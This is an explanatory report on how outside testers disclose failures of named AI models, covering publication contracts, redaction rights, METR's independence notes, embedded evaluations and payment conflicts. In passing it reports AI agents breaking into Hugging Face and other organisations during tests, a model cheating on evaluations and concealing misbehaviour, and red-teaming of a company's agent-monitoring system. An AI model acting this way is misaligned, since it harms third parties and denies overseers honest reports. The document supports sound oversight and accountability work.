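# Publishing the failures of named AI models: how outside testers disclose, hear the developer, correct errors and check for change

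## What a named failure report is and who publishes one

A named failure report is a published finding that an identified AI model or product, in a stated version, produced a specified bad result, such as a false answer, unsafe advice, or an action that nobody authorised. Outsiders have found and published security holes in software in a similar way for decades, but the practice is newer for AI and has fewer settled customs.

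Most named failures come from tests and need not have harmed anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys reporting channels and proposes a new one, therefore distinguishes flaws from incidents. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, and an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A tester who gets a chatbot to give a dangerous recipe has found a flaw, and if a customer follows the recipe and is hurt, that is an incident.

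### Evaluation, red-teaming and the outside tester

An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives a model. This section uses vocabulary from *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. One question or problem is a test item, and one attempt at it is a trial. A tester who gives a model 100 items ten times each collects 1,000 responses. The failure rate is the share of those responses that the tester marks as failures under a stated definition. The harness is the software, tools, prompts and settings between the tester and the model.

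Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. The US military used the term "red team" in the 1960s for people who played the Soviet side, and people in computer security later adopted it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six AI red-teaming exercises and a large literature and found little agreement about what red-teaming was for or how to do it. The organisers of only three exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found.

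The two methods support different claims. Expert red-teamers usually try each scenario only once, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. A single attempt can show that a model is able to fail in a certain way, but it provides very little evidence of how often a user would meet the failure. A tester needs repeated trials to estimate that.

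A third-party tester is any person or body outside the developer that tests its model. Some writers use the term more strictly. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, reserve it for people with no contract with the developer and call contracted researchers "second-party". The broad sense is more common, and companies use it too, but the strict sense is useful because a contract can give the developer some control over what the tester publishes.

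### What a complete report states

Suppose a developer called Corvane offers a chatbot, and a group of pharmacists tests it. The company, product and numbers in this table are invented.

| Element | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Corvane Assistant 3.1, free tier |
| Date | 4 to 6 May 2026 |
| Harness | Public website, opened in the UK; default settings, web search on, a new conversation for each trial |
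| Prompts | Twelve wordings of one question: may a person on warfarin, a blood thinner, take ibuprofen? All twelve appear in an appendix |
| Definition of failure | The response calls the combination safe, or omits the risk of bleeding |
| Trials | 50 per wording, 600 in all |
| Failure rate | 84 of 600, or 14%; two of the wordings produced 61 of the 84 failures |
| Developer's answer | Corvane received the finding on 11 May and replied on 20 May that it had changed the free tier's instructions; the pharmacists print the reply in full |

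The finding would be harder to use without any one of these rows. Without the row about the two wordings, a reader would take 14% for a general rate, when the model failed 61% of the time on those two wordings and under 5% of the time on the other ten. The usual 95% interval would run from about 11% to 17% if the 600 responses were independent. Because the 50 answers to each wording resemble each other, the uncertainty about how real users would fare is wider than that.

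The rows on version and harness matter most to the developer. Companies told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, version, access channel and location to fix a failure, because the same model is available through many products and modes. Most existing reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

### Who does the testing

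Non-profit evaluators often work on severe risks with the developer's cooperation. In March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the visit as the first of its kind and reports that it uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

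Governments also run testing institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. In August 2026 it disclosed 19 actions by two models it named, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

Academics tend to compare products. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center at Columbia University compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. Journalistic raters make similar comparisons on a regular schedule. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested eleven named chatbots on ten false claims for the May 2026 edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*.

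Charities and campaign groups test AI models on the subjects they care about. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity that also campaigns against misinformation, asked several chatbots about fake images and false stories before and after publishing its own fact checks of them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times.

Commercial firms sell testing, often to the developers, which raises questions about payment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that leading AI companies use one such firm, Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States.

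These kinds of tester overlap. NewsGuard is both a business and a journalistic rater. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) has contributors from universities and small firms, but also from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which build models. It measures how well models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. How a tester got access is a better guide to how far to trust a report than what kind of tester it is.

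### Public products and unreleased models

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran and put them to popular chatbots and search engines. They didn't need the developers' permission to ask the questions or publish the results, and a tester in this position decides what to publish and when.

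Ordinary customers still accept terms of service, which limit this freedom. Some terms forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and Longpre and Appel argue that broad readings of such clauses deter people from looking for flaws. Maple and colleagues left closed models out of their benchmark partly because the terms of hosted systems may prohibit adversarial testing.

A tester can see an unreleased model only if the developer allows it, normally under a confidentiality agreement that sets out who controls publication. The agreement may provide for pre-publication review, in which the developer reads a draft to check confidentiality or factual accuracy, or it may give the developer an approval right, which is the power to block or redact the report. A phrase like "the company reviewed the report before publication" can leave unclear which of these the developer had.

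One tester can be in both positions with the same model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports in its entry on OpenAI that outside assessors of GPT-5 received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidate. It also reports that evaluators may publish without the company's approval once the model is out, if they run their evaluations independently on the deployed model. A tester who finds a failure in an early checkpoint may therefore have to find it again as a member of the public before they can publish it.

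Privileged access can also mean that the tester is testing a different configuration from the one the public uses. After outside testers disclosed incidents in August 2026, OpenAI (2026) responded that some cyber evaluations use custom configurations with lowered safeguards, and that these do not show how models normally behave in public deployments. The point is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in making it. A report that names a model without saying that its safeguards were lowered misleads people who use the ordinary product.

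### Four ways to disclose

A tester who has confirmed a failure can report it privately to the developer and tell no one else. The developer may then fix the flaw, but users learn nothing, and no outsider can tell whether the developer fixed it.

Testers can also publish aggregate results without naming the models, as NewsGuard did for the first year of its audits of leading chatbots. An average can show readers how often chatbots in general repeat falsehoods, but it doesn't help them choose one. In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) published scores for named chatbots for the first time, in an edition where the average rate of repeated falsehoods had reached 35%, up from 18% a year earlier.

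The tester can also give the developer notice before naming the model. Notice may include a right of reply, which means that the developer sees the finding and the tester considers and publishes the developer's answer, but the developer cannot stop publication. Notice may also start a fix window, a period before publication for the developer to repair the problem. A newspaper that says it "gave the company notice" would mean that it offered a right of reply, while a security researcher would use the same phrase to mean a fix window.

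Finally, the tester can name the model immediately. People often post jailbreaks on social media this way, which Longpre and colleagues attribute partly to reporting channels that even experienced researchers have trouble finding.

People often use the two extremes, the discreet email and the public shaming. Shayne Longpre, quoted with colleagues in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), says neither ensures that anyone fixes the problem. A report can also fall between the extremes. Maple and colleagues give an overall grade for each of their eight named systems, but pool the results for each category of harm, such as weapons or self-harm, across all eight.

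Naming also separates the companies named in a published test, called target companies, from comparable companies it leaves out, called non-target companies. After Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of face-analysis products, researchers used this division to look for effects of naming.

### Coordinated disclosure, and where AI differs

Coordinated disclosure is software security's standard compromise between silence and immediate publication. The finder tells those who can fix the flaw, everyone keeps it quiet while they work, and the details are published on an agreed date. The deadline protects the finder from a company that would otherwise delay publication indefinitely. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), a coordinator for large software projects, gives 90 days as the longest embargo his projects accept. AI testers are adopting this practice at a time when, according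 to Stanley, a flood of reports is straining it.

One reason the custom fits AI imperfectly is that a model's outputs vary from run to run, whereas a conventional software bug can usually be reproduced by following the same steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls this variability unavoidable even when an assessor tries to replicate a test exactly. A single output is therefore weak evidence, whether a tester uses it to show how often a model fails or the developer uses it to show that the failure is fixed. Longpre and Appel want reports on bad outputs to include a statistical measure of how often those outputs appear.

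One flaw may also affect many developers' models. A prompt that makes one chatbot fail often makes others fail too, so there may be no single company to notify and no single date on which the flaw is fixed. The finder has to tell everyone affected. Only eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed coordinate with other organisations. Longpre and Appel propose a central body that would pass each report to every affected party and set the publication date. Such a body would not help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers cannot repair copies already in circulation.

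### The interests at stake

Users have the simplest interest: they need warnings that come in time and that they can act on. NPR's test is a good example, though its results were mostly reassuring. On average, chatbots correctly debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, so NPR could tell its audience where to be more careful.

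A failure report can damage a developer's reputation, unfairly if the test was poor or the model version was out of date. Developers also have reason to play findings down. Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks himself, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies grade the severity of such findings on their own opaque scales, and that a flaw one company rates as most severe may hardly count at another.

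Publishing a recipe for an attack could also hurt other people. Maple and colleagues treated each disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They withheld the attack prompts and code, and kept the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. Without the prompts, readers cannot check the results for themselves.

The tester risks its own credibility. If it makes a wrong accusation, it should publish a visible correction explaining what was wrong and what follows from the error. In the worst case, it should issue a retraction, withdrawing the result as unreliable and giving the reason. News coverage can also focus on the tester's mistakes. When models from three companies reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular, the companies pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving the firm, as Semafor reported.

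However, a body that tests unreleased models needs the developer to invite it back, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers worry about what embedded evaluators might uncover. They propose that the developer see each report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. A tester who uses only public products has less to lose by offending a company, but also has less access.

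## Securing the right to publish before testing

A tester who needs a developer's help to reach a model has the most bargaining power before the work begins. Once the tests are over, the developer knows what the report will contain, and the tester may have spent weeks on results they have no right to release. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on who reads the draft, what the developer may remove and on what grounds, and whether the tester may tell readers about the removals. A tester who uses only the public product signs no such agreement but must still consider the product's terms of service.

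### OpenAI's contract excerpts

An appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from its contracts with outside testers for testing models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one contract, because the tester is a "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" in another. The "Supplier" and "Researcher" passages give the tester different rights.

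The publication clause for suppliers lets testers use their own work for research, academic publication and education, on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, and it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information unless OpenAI gives express written permission beforehand. The tester must also submit the text for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

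The approval condition applies even to a report with nothing confidential in it. The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and does not limit its reasons for refusing, so OpenAI has a full right of approval. In the body of the post, OpenAI gives a narrower purpose for its review and approval, which is to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. That is a statement of policy, and nothing in the excerpt would let a supplier contest a refusal on other grounds. The ban on commercial use could also cause problems for a newspaper or a firm that sells ratings.

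The same clause treats OpenAI's "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with their outputs and anything the tester created or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the tester proposes to publish, regardless of when the test took place. If a tester finds a failure in May and OpenAI releases the model in June, the outputs no longer come from a non-public model when the tester proposes to publish in July.

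However, the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models. If the tester worked on an early checkpoint and OpenAI released a later one under the same name, the early checkpoint's outputs stay confidential.

A general confidentiality clause is even broader. It covers any information about OpenAI's business, products or technology that the tester gets access to, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. Results are therefore confidential by default, and the tester cannot tell readers what powers OpenAI had over the report. The clause exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that a third party was entitled to share.

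The terms for researchers are less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A non-commercial or academic publication may include information that OpenAI approved in writing or that came from a version OpenAI has made generally available. Either condition is enough, so a researcher can publish results from the public version without asking, while a supplier needs approval for every publication. Researchers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

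### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

OpenAI gave a similar account in 2025, when it answered questions from the Future of Life Institute about the testing of its o3 model. Testers needed approval to publish results from before the release, but not results from independent tests of the released model. In its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, OpenAI used excerpts that both sides had agreed on or written, but it kept the final say. Sometimes it wrote its own summary of the findings and showed it to the evaluator before release.

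Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected one arrangement that OpenAI did not: a commitment in advance to reproduce an independently written report in the model card without redactions. It is unclear which evaluators got this term, which favours the tester, because Zhipu also selected the option under which the company publishes a report after possible redactions. It wrote that it *intended* to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them, so outsiders cannot ask them whether it kept its commitment. xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so the question of publication did not arise.

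Developers other than OpenAI also control their private evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a report on the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside an AI company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence.

### METR's notes on its own independence

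METR's reports on OpenAI's models give some idea of how an approval right works in practice. OpenAI lists METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 among the publications it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy. METR opened its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a "note on independence", explaining that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post because METR had received sensitive information.

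METR put the same note at the top of its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR explained in a footnote that it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It was free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that was public by then.

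METR warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR still supported the arrangement, because it thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence and it wanted to try third-party evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

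These notes are candid and quite useful to readers. METR's statement that it changed no conclusions is evidence about this one report. The informal understanding is weaker evidence, because OpenAI kept the legal power to act otherwise. The published notes may also be a biased sample, because if OpenAI had blocked a report, its note would not have been published either.

OpenAI did approve some unflattering material. METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. The resulting capability figures are in dispute. But METR's overall conclusion was reassuring, since it did not believe that the model reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, so the episode is not evidence of how OpenAI would handle an alarming conclusion.

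### The investigation at OpenAI in August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, went to OpenAI to examine how the agents had behaved. The terms of their investigation appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

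The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI first gave them two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, after they had questioned in their first report how OpenAI assembled the data and pointed out in their second that the data was incomplete. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators had seven specific questions to answer. The scope left out earlier incidents from training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's handling of its own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and were not tasked with verifying.

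The two sides agreed at the outset that the investigators could publicly describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Where it did so, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the gap. If they could not agree, the investigators could still rely on the redaction summary statement at the front of the report, where they gave their own judgement of whether anything important was missing. They wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

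The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, on grounds of intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words. According to a footnote, OpenAI also removed some quantitative detail about the transcripts.

OpenAI's influence went beyond redaction. After receiving the company's feedback, METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The redaction statement does not cover these edits, and readers cannot judge how much they softened the text. Two months earlier, METR had been able to report that OpenAI's review of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol did not change the tone.

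### The case against the August terms, and the defence

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms, limited the scope to the week of the attack, and given the researchers only a few days' access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gave the same week, 7 to 13 July, and noted that the activities leading up to the breach had begun in May. The formal scope started earlier than that week, on 26 June, but METR acknowledges that virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so the criticism of the scope is fair in practice.

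METR had asked for more than the August terms allowed. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, it published its view of how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions would be what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment. The August terms excluded earlier incidents from training, which made it hard to answer how the motives arose.

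Critics also object to the quality of the analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the investigators delegated much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR said they did so because there were over a thousand very long transcripts. With more days on site, they could have checked more by hand, but three people could hardly have read everything.

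METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it was aware its report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls as it drafted, edited and redacted the report.

The investigators still stand by their substantive conclusions. They found OpenAI forthcoming. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, extended their access when they found gaps, and brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way. Suhas Subramanyam, a US congressman, complained to reporters that it is still voluntary for companies to report such incidents. Without the investigators, the public might have had only OpenAI's account, which The Indian Express found less detailed on the events that both reports covered.

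The report is therefore good evidence on the seven questions it answers. It cannot reassure anyone about what happened outside them.

Another exercise at OpenAI that summer had tighter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact to remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, and said they expected more transparency in future. There are good reasons to keep the details of a security system private, but they do not seem to justify stopping evaluators from disclosing that a redaction was made at all.

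### Whether embedded evaluators may publish freely

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But employees see a great deal that they aren't allowed to publish, so this access alone doesn't give evaluators the right to publish.

Anthropic's pledge leaves that question open. In October and November, METR published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but reviewing a company's own report differs from investigating inside the company.

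OpenAI's evaluators may not publish freely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, have described their publication terms in some detail. Transluce's terms appear in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's. The table compares both sets of terms with the summer's exercises.

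| Exercise | What OpenAI may remove | What evaluators may tell readers about removals | Other limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Agreed wording in the text, and a statement on whether anything important is missing | Dates and questions fixed in advance |
| METR and Redwood, monitoring review | Sensitive information | Nothing independently | Broad summary only |
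| Transluce, six-week pilot | May request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | No results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research, four-month pilot | May request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

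The November terms give readers more information about redactions than the monitoring review did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI declines to confirm something a staff member told Apollo, Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for, with OpenAI's answers. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings.

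Transluce's pilot terms bar it from publishing results from internal-only models, which is a serious restriction. According to Forlini, an internal research prototype led the attack on Hugging Face. The August investigators could write about that model, but Transluce could not publish equivalent results about a similar model. The committee would learn of such results, but it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation.

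OpenAI's protocols also have a section on publication and "responsible disclosure periods", which suggests that testers may have to give OpenAI time to fix problems before they publish. Goodfire, by contrast, will publish some findings, but the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Much of the criticism in November concerned access, which limits what there is to publish. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Mother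 Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, added that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams. Transluce confirms this for its own staff and says its access is not "employee-like".

thezvi makes a further point: none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whatever the merits of those dismissals, he argues, they may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators.

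### Testing without a contract

A tester can avoid all these negotiations by using the public product, as METR sometimes does. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations and labels the reports on OpenAI's models "Partnership" and the June 2025 report on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". Without the developer's help, a tester gives up early access, versions without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning.

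Terms of service are then the main contract that matters. Some software licences forbid certain methods, such as automated collection, and also forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's consent. Programmers call the publishing bans "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests displeased Oracle in the 1980s. A tester should save a dated copy of the terms for the exact product it will use and check them for rules on testing methods and publication. A company that thinks a tester has broken the terms can close the tester's account or sue.

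A safe harbour would reduce this risk. It is a company's public promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and Appel want AI developers to attach such promises to broad programmes for reporting flaws. Software companies already make them to people who look for security holes, but these promises may not protect someone who measures how often a chatbot gives false medical advice. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so a tester comparing several companies' models has to check each company separately. If the rules include a waiting period before publication, the tester gives up some control over timing in exchange for the protection.

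In the best-known lawsuit in this area, X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023, after the non-profit published reports criticising the platform for hate speech and misinformation. As Nayar explained for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, X alleged breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. X claimed that CCDH had breached the contract by collecting posts automatically, which broke the terms of service.

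A federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against CCDH on 25 March 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). The institute and other civil-liberties groups had supported CCDH, arguing that companies should not use contract claims to punish criticism, or recover damages that stem only from harm to their reputation (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). X appealed, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others asked the appeal court to uphold the dismissal. Anyone who wants to rely on the ruling would need to check the state of the appeal first.

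Even if the dismissal stands, it gives AI testers only limited protection. One trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and collecting posts from a social network differs from trying to make a chatbot misbehave. A company can also sue for defamation, whatever its terms of service. Even a successful defense can be expensive. X has sued another watchdog, Media Matters for America, in several countries, and Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an appeal court allowed the cases in Ireland and Singapore to go ahead. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars.

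### Clauses to ask for

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer from the warfarin example, invites the pharmacists to test its next assistant before launch. They should first ask to limit Corvane's review to confidential information and factual errors, with a deadline of, say, 15 working days, after which they may publish. They would consider comments on accuracy but decide whether to accept them. This would turn the kind of informal understanding that METR had with OpenAI into a right. Corvane could reasonably object that a short deadline would rush its check for trade secrets, and it might share less as a result. The pharmacists could offer one extension if Corvane gives a reason.

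The contract should also list the grounds for redaction. "Non-public information" is too broad, since it covers nearly everything a tester learns inside a company. It is more workable to name trade secrets, personal data and instructions that would help an attacker, and to include Apollo's rule that an unfavourable finding is not in itself a reason to redact. A developer can't foresee every kind of sensitive information, so it will also want a general category. If the contract includes one, someone outside the product team should settle disputes. An outside arbitrator would be more independent than a committee of the developer's board, but would cost more and need access to the secrets in dispute.

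If the pharmacists can secure only one right, it should be the right to describe the terms and disclose that redactions were made. Corvane gives up little by granting it, and without it readers can't judge any of the other terms. The main argument against it is that a notice could help attackers, for example by showing them that Corvane removed two pages on one safeguard. The pharmacists can avoid most of that risk by describing only in general terms how the redactions affect the conclusions.

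The agreement needs a separate clause on release dates. The pharmacists should be free to publish results from a version once Corvane releases it, and to retest any public version without approval, as every other customer can. They should also keep the right to reuse their own questions, because a broad definition of "work product" could make those confidential. Terms for checkpoints that are never released are harder to settle, because Corvane may have fixed the failure before launch, and a report on it could mislead customers about the product they use. But the Hugging Face attack showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. A reasonable compromise would let the pharmacists publish these results after a fixed period, provided they clearly state the version and any repair.

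The pharmacists may discover something too dangerous to keep private until the review ends. OpenAI's wording for researchers permits disclosure when a law or court requires it, but a tester may want to warn a regulator before being legally required to. A clause could allow this for a serious and immediate risk to life. Corvane would worry about false alarms and leaks. Limiting the exception to named public authorities, with notice to Corvane at the same time, would partly address this.

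Every other party with a say over publication should sign the same terms. In October 2024, about 40 researchers tested several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials withheld the finished report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The institute declined to comment. A right to publish that bound only the developers would not have helped. Public bodies may refuse to give up control of their own reports, but they might let participants publish their findings separately if the official report has not appeared after six months.

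A tester who depends on future access could also ask for several rounds of testing in one agreement. Corvane would then find it harder to punish a critical first report by withholding the next invitation, and the pharmacists would have less reason to soften that report. But Corvane could be stuck with a careless tester, so the agreement could let it end the arrangement for a breach of security or confidentiality, but not because it dislikes the findings.

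## How testers are paid and how payment shapes what they publish

Testers whose contract lets them publish a failure may still keep quiet to avoid embarrassing a customer. A firm that sells protection against failures has the opposite incentive, to find many of them and publicize them widely. To judge a report, a reader needs to know who paid for the test and what else the tester sells.

### When the developer pays

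OpenAI recruits dozens of outside experts to attack its models before release and pays those who will accept money, according to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*. It also hires specialist firms, including Haize Labs, which helped test GPT-4o. Leonard Tang, the firm's chief executive, told Sherwood News that AI needed a third-party tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". He also said OpenAI had paid Haize Labs for its work and that Anthropic was a customer.

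Those statements are hard to reconcile, although they don't show that Haize Labs went easy on anyone. A developer that pays for red-teaming usually wants to hear about failures, because it can fix them before its customers find them. Most of the testers Sherwood News interviewed thought that OpenAI had listened to them and made changes.

This kind of payment therefore rewards testers for finding failures and reporting them privately, but gives them no reason to publish. OpenAI's testers usually sign nondisclosure agreements, and two of those interviewed would speak only anonymously because of theirs. A firm that publishes an unflattering report about one client may also worry about how other potential clients will react. The failures that do become public tend to be ones the developer has already dealt with. The GPT-4 system card, for example, showed harmful answers from an early version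 beside the released model's answers to the same prompts.

The incentives are worse when the developer wants a test result to show to customers or regulators, because it then has a reason to look for a lenient tester. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

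Koivula and Tlaie also list less obvious ties. A tester may depend on one developer for most of its income, or its staff may hope to work for a company they are assessing. Some staff may own shares they can't yet sell in AI companies where they used to work. A developer could also buy a testing firm, and would then employ the people who had reported on its models and own their unpublished results.

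### Who disclosed the Irregular incidents

AI models reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* attributes the incidents to an error Irregular made in setting up the tests, compounded by the way the models behaved. Dan Lahav, the firm's chief executive, discussed the incidents in the piece.

The developers told the public before Irregular did, starting with Anthropic on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the evaluations dated back to April, so the earliest incident may have been three or four months old by then. Most of that delay seems to have occurred because nobody had noticed the incidents. Anthropic found them when it searched 141,006 past test runs after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Blaze's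 *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

Anthropic notified Irregular, and Meta later said it had learned of its own case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four companies in late July. OpenAI disclosed its case in early August, Meta followed within days, and Google disclosed last, in the middle of September, about seven weeks after Irregular told it.

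Irregular disclosed little in the meantime. When a reporter asked whether the three companies then publicly known were the only ones affected, Irregular replied that its investigation was continuing and that it could not go into further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It described the three cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and added that there were "no current open issues". Martin published this on 7 August, when Irregular already knew about Google, if Constantin's dates are right.

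On 14 August, Irregular published an account of what went wrong and what it had done to fix it, but didn't say how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the account heavy on "marketing spin" and said its wording made several compromises sound like one, The Blaze reports. Anthropic, by contrast, had reported three incidents across six runs.

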